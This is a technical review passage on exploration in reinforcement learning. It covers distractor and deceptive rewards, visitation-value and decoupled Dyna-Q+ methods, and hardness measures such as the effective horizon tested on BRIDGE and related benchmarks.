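In the wall gridworld, random play scored 0.59 ± 0, measured as a percentage of the discounted value of the 10,000 treasure. That treasure is worth about 2,600 after discounting over 135 steps, so random play earned about 15.3. Of the treasures on the near side of the wall, only the one worth 22 could still be worth that much after discounting, so random play seems to have found the best of the small treasures in every run. The ensemble with priors averaged 0.14%, or about 3.6, so it often earned less than random play.

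### Why the ensembles stopped exploring

According to Parisi and colleagues, the ensembles settled on the first reward they found in the gridworlds and barely explored afterwards. They suggest that this type of agent may be attracted to any state that gives feedback, even a penalty. In Deep Sea, the only feedback before the end comes from the small penalties for moving right, which mark the route to the final reward. If this explanation is correct, the penalties guided the agent, though they were meant to mislead it. Running the ensembles on Deep Sea without the penalties would test this.

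The settings may also have put the ensembles at a disadvantage. Their tables started with random values with a standard deviation of 1. An ensemble explores because some of its members overestimate untried actions, and a random value of 1 or 2 is too small to outweigh a known treasure worth 15. The priors did not help keep the estimates different, because Parisi and colleagues set them all to zero, which had worked best in their tests. However, the scale of the rewards can't be the whole explanation, because the ensembles usually got stuck in the deep gridworld too, where the treasures are worth only 1 and 2.

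### A separate value for exploration

The visitation value is designed to fix UCB's reliance on counts from the current state alone. It uses a second table, W, to estimate how thoroughly the agent has explored what lies beyond each action. One version updates W in much the same way as Q-learning updates Q:

W(s, a) ← W(s, a) + η [ n(s, a) + γ_w min W(s′, a′) − W(s, a) ]

The visit count n(s, a) replaces the reward, and γ_w is a discount factor for exploration. The minimum selects the least explored continuation. Multiplying W by 1 − γ_w gives a long-term count, which the agent uses in the UCB rule instead of the ordinary count. If an action ends the episode, its count enters the sum as though the agent stayed there forever. Otherwise, the sum would stop early and make the action look unexplored.

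Suppose the agent has tried every nearby action ten times, but there is an untried action that it can reach in d steps. If it takes the first step towards that action, the ordinary count is 10, while the long-term count is 10 × (1 − γ_wᵈ):

| Steps to the untried action | Ordinary count | Long-term count, γ_w = 0.9 | Long-term count, γ_w = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
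| 50 | 10 | 9.9 | 3.9 |

Most of the experiments used γ_w = 0.99. At that value, an untried action 50 steps away still makes the route towards it look much less explored than a route that leads nowhere new. The other version of the method sums future UCB bonuses instead of counts and chooses the action with the largest total.

Separating W from Q has several advantages. Bonuses shrink as the agent makes more visits, so a table that learns from rewards and bonuses together has a constantly changing target. Q avoids this by learning only from the task's rewards. A larger discount factor for W also lets the agent look further ahead when it explores than when it collects rewards. Finally, Q can be based on the agent going on to collect as much reward as possible and W on it going on to explore, whereas a combined table has to be based on a single course of action.

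The experiments do not measure these advantages separately. Even the strategy with the count-based bonus had a separate table for its final policy, so it failed because of what it didn't find, not because the bonus distorted that policy. The comparison with UCB is better evidence that looking ahead helps. The visitation value reduces almost exactly to UCB when γ_w is zero, and its performance in the toy gridworld improved as γ_w increased.

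### How much the comparison depends on its settings

With optimistic initial values, every strategy except random play learned the best policy in all 20 runs of the taxi, deep, prison and wall tasks. Even epsilon-greedy reached the treasure, a reward of 10,000. The distractors are therefore a serious problem only for agents that start with low initial values.

Parisi and colleagues object that optimistic initialisation requires knowing the largest possible reward and does not carry over well to neural networks. Their own method also uses the largest possible reward, since they multiply its exploration term by that reward divided by 1 − γ. They fill an optimistic table with the same value, which is 1,000,000 in the wall gridworld.

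The count-based bonus, by contrast, had a scale of 0.1 in every task. An agent that earned the full bonus at every step forever would collect a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10. In the wall gridworld, that is less than the discounted value of the 22-point treasure from the start state, so the agent had little reason to keep exploring once it had found that treasure. UCB used a scale based on the largest reward but still visited only a quarter of the states. Looking ahead therefore seems to be an advantage, but the wall results exaggerate the weakness of the other competing methods.

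The opposite happened in Deep Sea, where epsilon-greedy with optimistic initial values visited 98.8% of the states at N = 50 but never learned the best policy. It probably had too little training. Its training curve covers 100,000 steps, or 2,000 episodes, but a tabular agent with optimistic initial values may need up to 2,550 episodes for the ordinary version at this size. The version tested here has twice as many states because the chest contains either treasure or a bomb.

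Another objection is that the researchers designed most of the tasks alongside the method that performs best on them. The prison cell, for example, comes from the three-by-three grid they used to illustrate the weaknesses of ordinary counts. The taxi task is better evidence because a version of it already existed. With short episodes, the visitation value solved it in every run, while no other method averaged more than 19% of the best return.

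The visitation value had a smaller advantage in versions where moves sometimes failed. There, UCB and the count-based bonus also solved the toy and prison gridworlds, though more slowly. Parisi and colleagues attribute this to the extra exploration that random moves provide, but they also trained the agents for longer. The version of their method that uses counts settled on a distractor in 2 of 50 runs in the deep gridworld and 1 of 50 in the prison gridworld.

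The method also depends on exact counts. For environments where these fail, Parisi and colleagues suggest pseudo-counts but did not test them. A neural network would also have to estimate W there, and its errors could spread from one state to another. The results therefore show that looking ahead helps an agent escape distractors in small environments, but not that it would do so in Atari games.

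### A frozen lake with two goals

Lee and colleagues used a simpler task with a single distractor in their 2026 study of reward inflation. Their map is an 8 × 8 version of FrozenLake, a standard task in which the agent crosses slippery ice and often slides in an unintended direction. The distractor is a goal worth 0.25, at least five moves from the start, while a goal worth 1 is at least fourteen moves away. Reaching either goal or falling into a hole ends the episode.

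The agent's Q-table starts at zero. Lee and colleagues tested its final greedy policy over 1,000 episodes and counted a run as trapped if the policy reached the smaller goal more often than the larger one. Without inflation, 6 of 32 runs were trapped when ε fell from 1 to 0.01 over the first million steps, and none were trapped when it fell over the full two million. The map is a fairly easy test of exploration, since ordinary epsilon-greedy avoids the trap if ε falls slowly enough.

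The share of trapped runs rose sharply at high rates of inflation:

| Inflation per 100,000 steps | Trapped runs, faster fall in ε | Trapped runs, slower fall in ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 28.1% | 0% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 59.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 96.9% |

A rough calculation may explain the jump between 10% and 50%. Suppose the agent has learned the value of the larger goal and then stops visiting it. Its table keeps the old value while the reward for the smaller goal grows. A reward of 0.25 exceeds 1 after about 340,000 steps at 50% inflation and about 1.45 million steps at 10%. With the faster fall in ε, the agent has a million steps with very little exploration, which is long enough for the smaller goal to overtake the larger one at 50% but not at 10%.

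Trapped runs are defined by visits, not reward. A policy that reached the smaller goal in 45% of episodes and the larger one in 40% would count as trapped, even though it would earn about twice as much as a policy that always reached the smaller goal. This matters on slippery ice, where an agent heading for the larger goal may slide into the smaller one.

### Decoupled Dyna-Q+

*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation in Intrinsic Motivation Methods* (Rezan, 2025) tested the benefits of separation more directly. The experiments use Dyna-Q, a form of Q-learning that records how the environment responds to actions and replays the recorded transitions between real steps. Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus for actions the agent has not tried recently. It stores what it learns from both rewards and bonuses in one Q-table, so the bonuses can distort the final policy.

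The decoupled versions explore with one table and take the final policy from another, which is trained only on the task's rewards. The exploring table learns from bonuses alone in one version and from both bonuses and rewards in the other. Rezan compared all four agents on Deep Sea and on Hallway, a corridor with a goal ten cells to the right. In Hallway, the reward is -0.01 for moving right, 0 for moving left, and 1 for each step spent staying at the goal. Each episode lasts 20 steps.

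| Agent | Deep Sea, sizes 8 to 30 | Hallway ending at the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q | Never finds the best route | Does not learn the best policy |
| Dyna-Q+ | Gets worse above about size 15 | Finds the goal but settles on an inferior policy |
| Decoupled, bonuses only | Solves sizes up to 24 | Learns the best policy in about 4,000 steps |
| Decoupled, bonuses and rewards | Solves every size | Gets stuck in a loop before learning to stay |

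Because Dyna-Q+ uses one table, its bonuses kept drawing it away from the goal in Hallway after it had found the reward. Both decoupled agents avoided this, but their results differed depending on whether rewards influenced exploration.

In Deep Sea, agents learned the route to the prize more quickly when they followed rewards as well as exploration bonuses, because the rewards drew them back to the prize. An agent that explores only for bonuses may reach the prize once and then spend a long time elsewhere, so the table that learns the route has to rely mainly on replayed experience.

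In Hallway, rewards misled the agent. The state includes the agent's previous cell as well as its current one, so having just arrived at the goal and having stayed there are different states. The agent repeatedly arrived, stayed for one step to collect a reward, stepped left and came back. It had learned that this loop earned rewards but had not yet tried staying for a second step. Reaching the goal takes ten moves, and in the remaining ten steps the loop earns four rewards, while staying put earns ten. The bonus for the untried action grew until the agent stopped repeating the loop.

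Rezan created this trap unintentionally but kept it because it exposed a weakness. Using separate tables keeps bonuses out of the final policy, but deceptive rewards can still misdirect exploration if the exploring table learns from them. Ignoring rewards during exploration avoids the trap, but it made exploration less efficient in the larger versions of Deep Sea.

Decoupling was also a disadvantage in one changing maze. After a wall closed the route that the agents had learned, Dyna-Q+ adapted faster than either decoupled agent. The decoupled agents kept rehearsing outdated transitions that made the old route look open. But when a shortcut opened and the old route remained available, both decoupled agents switched to the shortcut without the temporary drop in performance that Dyna-Q+ suffered.

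### Misleading rewards with continuous states

*An Empirical Study of Exploration Strategies for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Yasui, 2020) introduces six small environments, each intended to isolate one difficulty, such as sparse or highly variable rewards. The agent's position is continuous and is converted into features for learning by a set of overlapping grids, so the environments are not strictly tabular, but they are simple enough to calculate what a good policy and a typical bad one would earn. In most of them, the best policy is worth about 1 and the policy an agent is likely to get stuck in is worth about 0.01.

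The environment for misleading rewards, Antishaping, is a corridor with an exit at each end. The agent starts near the middle, about 100 steps from either exit. Leaving earns a reward of 2.73, which is worth about 1 at the start after discounting with γ = 0.99. The agent also receives a small reward at every step, which peaks at 0.0001 in the middle. Staying there forever is worth 0.0001/(1 − 0.99), or 0.01.

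Like the corridor with the fountain and the sink, Antishaping is hard because of what the agent learns. Each random move covers 0.005 of the length of Antishaping's corridor on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Random play would therefore need about 2,000 steps to leave, enough for about 250 exits in the 500,000 steps of training. But if an agent learns to move back towards the middle wherever it is, its chance of drifting to an exit before it returns is less than one in 10¹⁸.

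Three of the other environments also contain distractors, although Yasui designed them to test something else. In VarianceWorld, the left exit always gives a reward of 0.011, and the right exit gives a random reward that averages 1.1. In AlpineSki, a skier can go downhill immediately for a reward of 0.01 or first cross the mountain to a slope that gives about 1.2. WindyJump has a small, safe reward on the left and a large one beyond a pit on the right. A failure in these environments could therefore come from the distractor as well as from the difficulty Yasui meant to test.

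Only one method, Linear Upper Confidence Least Squares, found a near-optimal policy in all six environments. When choosing an action, it adds a margin to each action's estimated value based on how uncertain that estimate is. Yasui also found that adding a bonus to the estimated values generally led to much better exploration than adding one to the rewards. This is consistent with the advantage of the visitation value, which also adds its exploration term to Q when the agent acts and leaves the rewards unchanged.

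Yasui ran each setting 72 times and chose the one with the best median result, because runs tended to either succeed or fail. The median can hide many failures. If 30 of the 72 runs got stuck at the small reward and the rest found the best policy, the median would be the same as if every run had succeeded.

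## Measuring how hard and how misleading a task is

Yasui wrote each environment by hand to isolate one difficulty, and three of them ended up with an extra distractor reward. Other researchers choose tasks by properties they can set in a generator or calculate from a full table of states, actions and rewards. A hardness measure is a number calculated from such a table to predict how difficult a task is to learn. Most hardness measures give little information about whether a task's rewards are misleading. The effective horizon comes closest to measuring this, because it depends on how valuable actions appear when the agent follows a poor policy afterwards.

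### A generator with separate settings

*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) describes a generator of small tasks with eleven settings. Six apply widely: reward delay, the length of the action sequence that earns a reward, reward sparsity, randomness, irrelevant features, and how the agent observes the state. The other five are for continuous movement: the largest allowed action, the length of a time step, the size of the target, the order of the dynamics (whether an action sets speed or acceleration, for example), and a penalty for strong actions.

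The discrete tasks in the experiments have eight states and eight actions, and a quarter of the states end the episode. The generator randomly sets where each action leads and what earns a reward. Training DQN for 20,000 steps took about 35 seconds on one laptop core, so researchers can test many settings quickly.

DQN, Rainbow and A3C all did well when rewards came immediately and worse as the delay grew, with A3C declining the most. Requiring longer sequences of actions lowered scores more than lengthening the delay did. One likely reason is that longer sequences, unlike longer delays, make rewards harder to find by chance. If a reward depends on three particular actions in a row, random play completes them on average once in 512 attempts.

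None of the eleven settings controls deception. The penalty for strong actions looks closest because it resembles a penalty for following the good path, but it doesn't make early rewards lead the agent away from the best policy. The continuous task has no obstacles and rewards the agent at each step for the distance it moves towards the target. Suppose an action of strength 1 moves the agent 1 unit and has a penalty of λ. If λ is less than 1, every step towards the target immediately earns a positive reward. If λ is greater than 1, standing still is the best policy.

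In the discrete experiments every reward is worth 1, so a small reward can't draw the agent away from a larger one. A random task may still contain a trap by chance, for example if the easiest sequence to find also ends the episode. Researchers can't deliberately create such a trap or adjust its strength, because there is no setting that gives a short sequence a small reward and a longer one a large reward.

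### Diameter and suboptimality gap

Conserva and Rauber's software package, Colosseum, calculates hardness measures for existing kinds of tasks. In *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022), they used the results to choose a benchmark. They distinguish the difficulty of visiting all the states from the difficulty of working out the best policy from the data collected.

The diameter measures the difficulty of visiting states. If T(s₁ → s₂ | π) is the expected number of steps that policy π needs to get from state s₁ to state s₂, the diameter is

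D = max over s₁ ≠ s₂ of [ min over π of T(s₁ → s₂ | π) ]

In other words, it is the travel time between the two states that are furthest apart, for an agent that takes the best route.

The suboptimality gap measures how much an agent loses by taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards:

Δ(s, a) = V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a)

Here V∗(s) is the value of state s under the best policy. A small gap makes it hard to tell a bad action from the best one, so theorists add up 1/Δ(s, a) over all suboptimal actions to get a single measure of the task's difficulty. Conserva and Rauber point out that when all the gaps are small, this sum is large, yet a nearly optimal policy is easy to find because no mistake loses much value.

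The six-step corridor shows why neither measure detects deception. If the end of an episode counts as a move back to the start, the diameter is 5, whatever the rewards are. The gap for going left is 10 − 1 = 9 at the start and 10 at each of the other five steps, so the sum of the reciprocals of the gaps is 1/9 + 5/10, or 0.611. If going left at the start gave no reward, the sum would be 6/10, or 0.6. The distractor reward of 1 makes an epsilon-greedy agent ten times less likely to find the larger reward, but it raises the sum by less than 2%.

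Raising the distractor from 1 to 9.9 has the opposite effect. The gap at the start falls to 0.1 and the sum rises to 10.5, 17 times higher. Yet an agent that settles on the distractor now loses only 1% of the best return. The gap compares actions as if the agent will behave perfectly afterwards, but a deceptive reward misleads an agent that does not yet know how to do that.

### The Colosseum benchmark

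The benchmark has 80 tasks, 20 in each of four settings. The agent plays in episodes in two settings and acts without interruption in the other two. One setting in each pair is "ergodic", which means that the agent eventually visits every state whatever its policy. Colosseum achieves this by sometimes replacing the agent's action with a random one.

Conserva and Rauber chose tasks that vary widely in diameter and in the environmental value norm. For each state and action, the value of the next state has a standard deviation, and the value norm is the largest of these. It is zero in any task without randomness, so it too would be the same for the corridor with and without the distractor.

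Colosseum can build tasks from eight families, and the benchmark uses seven: RiverSwim, Taxi, FrozenLake, Deep Sea, two kinds of MiniGrid room (empty and connected), and SimpleGrid, a simplified version of the empty room. Of the 80 tasks, 37 come from the MiniGrid families and 10 from RiverSwim, where the agent can take a small reward near the start or swim upstream for a large one.

Conserva and Rauber tested three algorithms with theoretical guarantees, running each for 500,000 steps with 20 seeds per task. Optimistic Q-learning adds exploration bonuses, and PSRL uses posterior sampling. UCRL2, which they tested only on tasks without episodes, plans with the most favourable model of the environment that is consistent with its data. The table shows average normalised regret, where lower is better and the worst results are about 1.

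| Setting | Q-learning | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes, with some random actions | 0.81 | 0.30 | – |
| Episodes | 0.83 | 0.35 | – |
| No episodes, with some random actions | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| No episodes | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

PSRL did poorly on tasks without episodes partly because training was limited to ten minutes. It often reached the limit before completing a quarter of its steps, and then had to continue with the best policy it had found.

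In the setting without episodes or random actions, PSRL and UCRL2 had a regret of at most 0.02 on the two RiverSwim tasks. On the three Deep Sea tasks, all three algorithms had a regret of at least 0.78. A distractor reward was much less of an obstacle for these algorithms than a long route to the prize. This is expected of agents that explore systematically, since they keep testing actions they are uncertain about even after finding a reward.

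UCRL2's regret was higher on tasks with a larger diameter and value norm, which supports the way Conserva and Rauber selected the tasks. The benchmark therefore covers a good range of the two kinds of difficulty that these quantities measure. Any variation in deceptiveness is a by-product of the task families they started with.

### The effective horizon

The worst case for random exploration is a task in which only one sequence of actions earns a reward. With A actions and T steps per episode, there are Aᵀ sequences, and an agent may have to try about half of them. Deep reinforcement learning explores mostly at random, yet it solves many tasks where Aᵀ is extremely large. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) tries to explain why.

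Their explanation starts from a simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy), which has two settings, k and m. It chooses the actions for an episode one at a time, starting with the first:

1. For every possible sequence of k actions, play m episodes. In each, repeat the actions already chosen, then follow the sequence, then act at random until the episode ends.
2. Average the m returns for each sequence.
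3. Find the sequence with the highest average and keep its first action. Then move on to the next time step.

With k = 1, the algorithm tries each action m times, playing randomly afterwards, and picks the action with the best average result. With larger k, it looks further ahead by trying every sequence of the next k actions before playing randomly.

GORP uses T²Aᵏm steps of experience in total. This can be rewritten as T² × A^(k + log_A m), so the exponent combines the depth of the lookahead with the number of repetitions. Laidlaw and colleagues define

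H_k = k + log_A m_k

where m_k is the smallest m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. If no m is large enough, H_k is infinite. The effective horizon H is the smallest H_k over all values of k. A task with four actions and H = 5 needs about 4⁵, or 1,024, times T² steps.

The lookahead has an exact description in terms of value functions. Let Q¹ be the Q-function of random play, and let each further step of lookahead replace random play with the best choice at one more step:

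Qᵏ⁺¹(s, a) = R(s, a) + max Qᵏ(s′, a′)

The required lookahead is the smallest k for which always choosing the action with the highest Qᵏ is optimal. The number of repetitions depends on how clearly the best action stands out. If Δᵏ is the difference between the highest value of Qᵏ in a state and the next highest, then for tasks without negative rewards

H_k ≤ k + max log_A [ Qᵏ(s, a) V∗(s) / Δᵏ(s)² ] + log_A [ 6 log(2TAᵏ) ]

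The maximum is over states that an optimal policy can visit. Halving the difference requires about four times as many repetitions.

Laidlaw and colleagues separate sparsity from delay with three examples, which show that delay alone does not make exploration harder by this measure. If only one of the Aᵀ action sequences earns a reward, H is about T, which is no better than the worst case. If every correct action earns 1, H is small and hardly grows with T. If the environment instead pays the sum of those rewards at the end, H is just as small, because each correct action still raises the average return of random play.

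For example, H is at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*. PPO and DQN both solved this task in under 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵.

### Lookahead in the six-step corridor

The required lookahead bears directly on deception, as the corridor without costs shows. After a first move to the right, random play must choose right five more times to get the 10, so that move has a value of 10/32, or 0.31, compared with 1 for going left. An agent that trusts these values goes left. Each extra step of lookahead removes one random choice and doubles the value of going right:

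| Steps of lookahead | Value of right, six-step corridor | Value of right, four-step corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/32 = 0.31 | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| 2 | 10/16 = 0.63 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| 3 | 10/8 = 1.25 | 10/2 = 5 |

The four-step corridor needs one step of lookahead, and the six-step corridor needs three. In a corridor of L steps, k steps of lookahead are enough if 10/2^(L−k) > 1, so each step beyond the fourth adds one step of lookahead. A 30-step corridor needs 27 steps of lookahead.

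Two of the paper's theorems generalize the connection. One shows that a task whose only reward is 1 for reaching a goal never needs more than one step of lookahead, however far away the goal is. An action that leaves the goal within reach has a positive value, because random play has some chance of getting there, while an action that puts the goal out of reach has a value of zero. The values therefore rank these actions correctly even when they are tiny.

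In their other theorem, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that GORP must look ahead all T steps in the worst case. In their example, one first action gives a reward of 3/4 immediately and nothing later, while a single sequence starting with a different action gives 1 at the end. This task is a corridor with a near distractor. So a lookahead of more than one step is a sign that something other than distance, such as a competing reward or a penalty, is misleading random play.

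*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) turns this into a score between 0 and 1. The score is the share of choices in random play where the action that looks best under random play differs from the best action. In the six-step corridor, the two differ only at the start. An episode of random play has 1.97 choices on average, one of them at the start, so the score is 1/1.97, or about 0.51. If going left gave no reward, the score would be 0.

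### BRIDGE

To test the measure on familiar benchmarks, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a complete table of states and rewards for each task. So they built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic tasks: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen levels and 33 from MiniGrid. The largest tasks have tens of millions of states.

BRIDGE uses shortened versions of most games to make this possible. Episodes last between 10 and 200 steps, and in most Atari tasks the agent chooses only two actions per second. The *Montezuma's Revenge* task has 15 steps of 24 frames each, or about six seconds of play. That is long enough to earn a reward but too short for the agent to waste keys on the wrong doors. *Skiing* runs for 200 more frames after the agent's last action so that the game's delayed incentives still count. BRIDGE can therefore reveal deception in the opening seconds of a game but not in its later rewards.

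In about two-thirds of the tasks, one step of lookahead was enough. An agent could act optimally by choosing, at every step, the action that gives the best results when followed by random play. PPO was much more likely to succeed on these tasks within five million steps:

| One step of lookahead is enough | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 tasks | 24 tasks |
| No | 15 tasks | 36 tasks |

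PPO solved 77% of the tasks in the first row and 29% of those in the second. The 51 tasks in the second row are the best candidates in BRIDGE for deceptive rewards, since random play gives the wrong ranking of actions somewhere in each. The code for *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, available on PyPI, calculates the lookahead each task requires, so others could pick out these candidates and examine their rewards.

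The 24 tasks that PPO failed to solve even though one step was enough show why the measure also includes the number of repetitions. Random play can rank the actions correctly but reach the reward so rarely that an agent would need an enormous number of attempts to learn that ranking.

### How well the measure predicted PPO and DQN

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the effective horizon with four older estimates of how much experience a task requires. They checked how well each estimate ranked the tasks that an algorithm solved and how accurately a cut-off on the estimate separated solved tasks from unsolved ones.

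| Estimate based on | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Accuracy, PPO | Accuracy, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of action sequences | 0.24 | 0.15 | 63% | 76% |
| Number of states | 0.26 | 0.31 | 67% | 77% |
| Time for random play to try everything | 0.35 | 0.27 | 72% | 85% |
| Lookahead that ignores later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 | 75% | 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 86% | 86% |
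| The other algorithm's actual result | 0.77 | 0.77 | 85% | 99% |

The effective horizon predicted PPO's results more accurately than any of the older estimates, and about as accurately as DQN's results did. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN.

The accuracy for DQN is less impressive given that DQN solved 117 of the 155 tasks, so always predicting success would be right 75% of the time. Two of the older estimates reached 85%. PPO solved 95 tasks, so always predicting success for it would be right only 61% of the time.

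Unlike most of the older estimates, the effective horizon depends on the rewards. The researchers tested this on 77 versions of the MiniGrid tasks with extra rewards for progress, such as opening doors, by comparing the predicted change in the experience required with the actual change. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. Predictions based on lookahead that ignores later rewards had a weaker correlation for PPO (0.20) but a stronger one for DQN (0.70).

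The required lookahead plausibly matters more for PPO because PPO evaluates an action by how well its current policy does afterwards, and that policy starts close to random. In the six-step corridor, its early updates therefore favour going left, unless it learns the later moves quickly enough to raise the value of the first. Q-learning uses the highest estimated value for the next state, so a few visits to the 10 are enough to correct its table, but it gets stuck if it stops exploring before those visits. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their analysis of simplified relatives of both algorithms. Their guarantee for the PPO-like version covers only tasks that need one step of lookahead, while their guarantee for the DQN-like version allows more.

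### Random outcomes and different observations

The original definition covers only deterministic tasks. In a follow-up, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, gave a version that also works with random outcomes. With total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is

H̄_k = k + log_A (1/Δ_k²)

where Δ_k is the smallest difference, over all states and time steps, between the best action's value and the next best under Qᵏ. They also adapted GORP to random environments by training neural networks to estimate the values, and called the result SQIRL.

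On versions of the BRIDGE tasks with sticky actions, one step of lookahead was enough to earn at least 95% of the best return in more than half of the tasks. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that both failed. This is good evidence that the standard algorithms rely on the same property as SQIRL, though SQIRL failed on some tasks that PPO, DQN or both solved.

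*On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025) reported less encouraging results. It introduced Pharos, a library that can present the same task either as an image or as a list of numbers describing the state. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber trained DQN on many versions of four kinds of task: simple grids, frozen lakes, and variants of the Atari games *Freeway* and *Breakout*. They tried to predict DQN's regret from the diameter, the suboptimality gaps and the effective horizon together.

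Their results are R² scores, the share of the variation in regret that a linear model accounts for. The models for all tasks, for tasks with images and for tasks with lists of numbers also take the kind of task into account.

| Tasks in the model | R² |
|---|---|
| All tasks, both kinds of observation | 0.09 |
| All tasks, images only | 0.3 |
| All tasks, lists of numbers only | 0.6 |
| Frozen lakes | 0.96 |
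| *Breakout* variants | 0.92 |
| *Freeway* variants | 0.67 |
| Simple grids | 0.42 |

A single model for everything was almost useless, partly because a hardness measure is the same whether the agent sees an image or a list, even though DQN's regret can differ greatly between the two. DQN did better with lists in the simple grids and with images in the two Atari-like games.

The high scores for individual kinds of task warrant some caution. Each of these models has its own coefficients, which makes a good fit easier. For *Freeway*, only the kind of observation was a significant predictor, so the score of 0.67 is not evidence for the hardness measures. In the simple grids, the diameter was significant, but the model missed the effect of penalties, which is unsurprising because the diameter does not depend on rewards.

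The contrast with BRIDGE probably has several causes. Tasks are easier to rank when their difficulty differs by orders of magnitude, and BRIDGE includes tasks of very different difficulty from three benchmarks, whereas Pharos varies a few settings within four kinds of task. BRIDGE also doesn't present the same task in two forms. Laidlaw and colleagues measured the experience needed to find an optimal policy, while Conserva and colleagues measured reward lost during a fixed amount of training. The effective horizon seems useful for identifying large differences between tasks, but it seems to be a poor predictor of how well a particular network will perform with a particular kind of observation.

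### The Effective Horizon Challenge

If most popular benchmarks have a short effective horizon, good results on them are weak evidence of how well agents would cope with a long one. To address this, *The Effective Horizon Challenge* (Laidlaw, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 43 environments with much longer effective horizons than those of earlier benchmarks.

PPO found an optimal policy in only 8 of the 43 environments and DQN in 12, although the environments look easy in other respects. They have few states, short episodes and no randomness, and their rewards are shaped, which normally means the agent gets extra rewards for progress.

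| Algorithm | Solved in BRIDGE | Solved in the Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95 of 155 (61%) | 8 of 43 (19%) |
| DQN | 117 of 155 (75%) | 12 of 43 (28%) |

These results suggest deception more strongly than failures on a sparse task would. Shaped rewards give an agent frequent feedback, so it is unlikely to fail because it never finds a reward. More likely, the feedback leads it towards policies that are good but not the best. This is an inference from the design, and confirming it would require comparing each environment with a version without the misleading rewards.

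Small state spaces also mean that systematic exploration should work well. Laidlaw and colleagues prove in their original paper that R-MAX, an optimistic tabular algorithm, needs at most S × A × T steps in a deterministic task, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps per episode. For a task with 1,000 states, four actions and 50 steps per episode, the limit is 200,000 steps, whatever the effective horizon. The Challenge is therefore hard mainly for algorithms that depend on random exploration. An agent with a good neural version of optimism might do much better, so the Challenge is a promising test for the exploration methods that did well on Deep Sea.

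### A sparse task and a deceptive one can score the same

The effective horizon combines two numbers, and only one of them, the lookahead, responds to misleading rewards. A long effective horizon therefore doesn't show whether random play ranks the actions wrongly or ranks them correctly but almost never reaches the reward.

For three versions of the six-step corridor, the table compares GORP's requirements with the chance that an epsilon-greedy Q-learning agent finds the reward of 10 in one episode after it has learned from the early rewards.

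| Version of the corridor | Lookahead needed | Effective horizon | Chance of finding the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward on the left | 1 | 5 | 1 in 64 |
| Left pays 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 in 640 |
| Left pays 1, and each move to the right costs 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 1 in 6.4 million |

The effective horizon is 5 in every case, provided that a tie between actions counts as a failure. GORP achieves this with k = 5 and m = 1. It tries all 32 sequences of five actions once, and the sequence of five right moves has an even chance of going on to reach the reward of 10. If it does, GORP chooses right at the first step, whether going left gives 0 or 1. From the second step onwards, the lookahead reaches the end of the corridor, so GORP always chooses correctly. Smaller values of k need so many repetitions that H_k is above 5.

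The lookahead alone separates the three versions, so it is the more useful number for finding deceptive tasks, but it is not a complete test either. In the four-step corridor, one step of lookahead is enough, yet learning that going left gives a reward of 1 still lowers the epsilon-greedy agent's chance of finding the reward of 10 from 1 in 16 to 1 in 160. In the six-step corridor, raising the far reward from 10 to 1,000 reduces the required lookahead from three steps to one, but this doesn't help an agent that has settled on going left without ever reaching the far end.

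The MiniHack corridor with a fountain and a sink is a more extreme case. The fountain is three steps left of the start and gives a reward of 0.2, and the sink is 21 steps right and gives a reward of 1. With no discounting and plenty of time, the value of a cell under random play rises evenly from 0.2 at the fountain to 1 at the sink. A first move to the right is worth 0.33 and a first move to the left 0.27, so an agent that looked one step ahead using these values would head toward the sink. But once an epsilon-greedy agent has learned to prefer left everywhere, its chance of reaching the sink in an episode is 1 in 7 × 10²⁶.

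The difference arises because, for each decision, GORP tries every sequence equally often and doesn't use the results until it has finished. Laidlaw and colleagues separated exploration from learning in this way to make the algorithm easy to analyse. In an ordinary agent, each reward changes what the agent tries next, and a deceptive reward misleads the agent through that feedback. GORP has no such feedback while it is trying sequences, so a deceptive reward cannot mislead it in this way.

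Deceptive rewards can trap PPO and DQN, but both algorithms act almost at random early in training. In the corridor with the fountain, random play reaches the sink in one out of eight episodes, so an agent that explores for a few dozen episodes before settling on a strategy will probably find it. The feedback matters most when an agent commits to a strategy too early. This helps explain why the effective horizon, which measures what an agent could learn from random play, predicts the success of PPO and DQN as well as it does.

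A measure of deception for a particular learner would have to account for the learner's current policy. The "myopic exploration gap", an earlier measure that Laidlaw and colleagues discuss, does this. It depends on how much better a new policy could be and how rarely the current policy, with some random actions added, would follow the new policy's path. For an agent that prefers left throughout the six-step corridor with ε = 0.1, the improvement is 9 and the chance of following the path is 0.05⁶, or 1 in 64 million.

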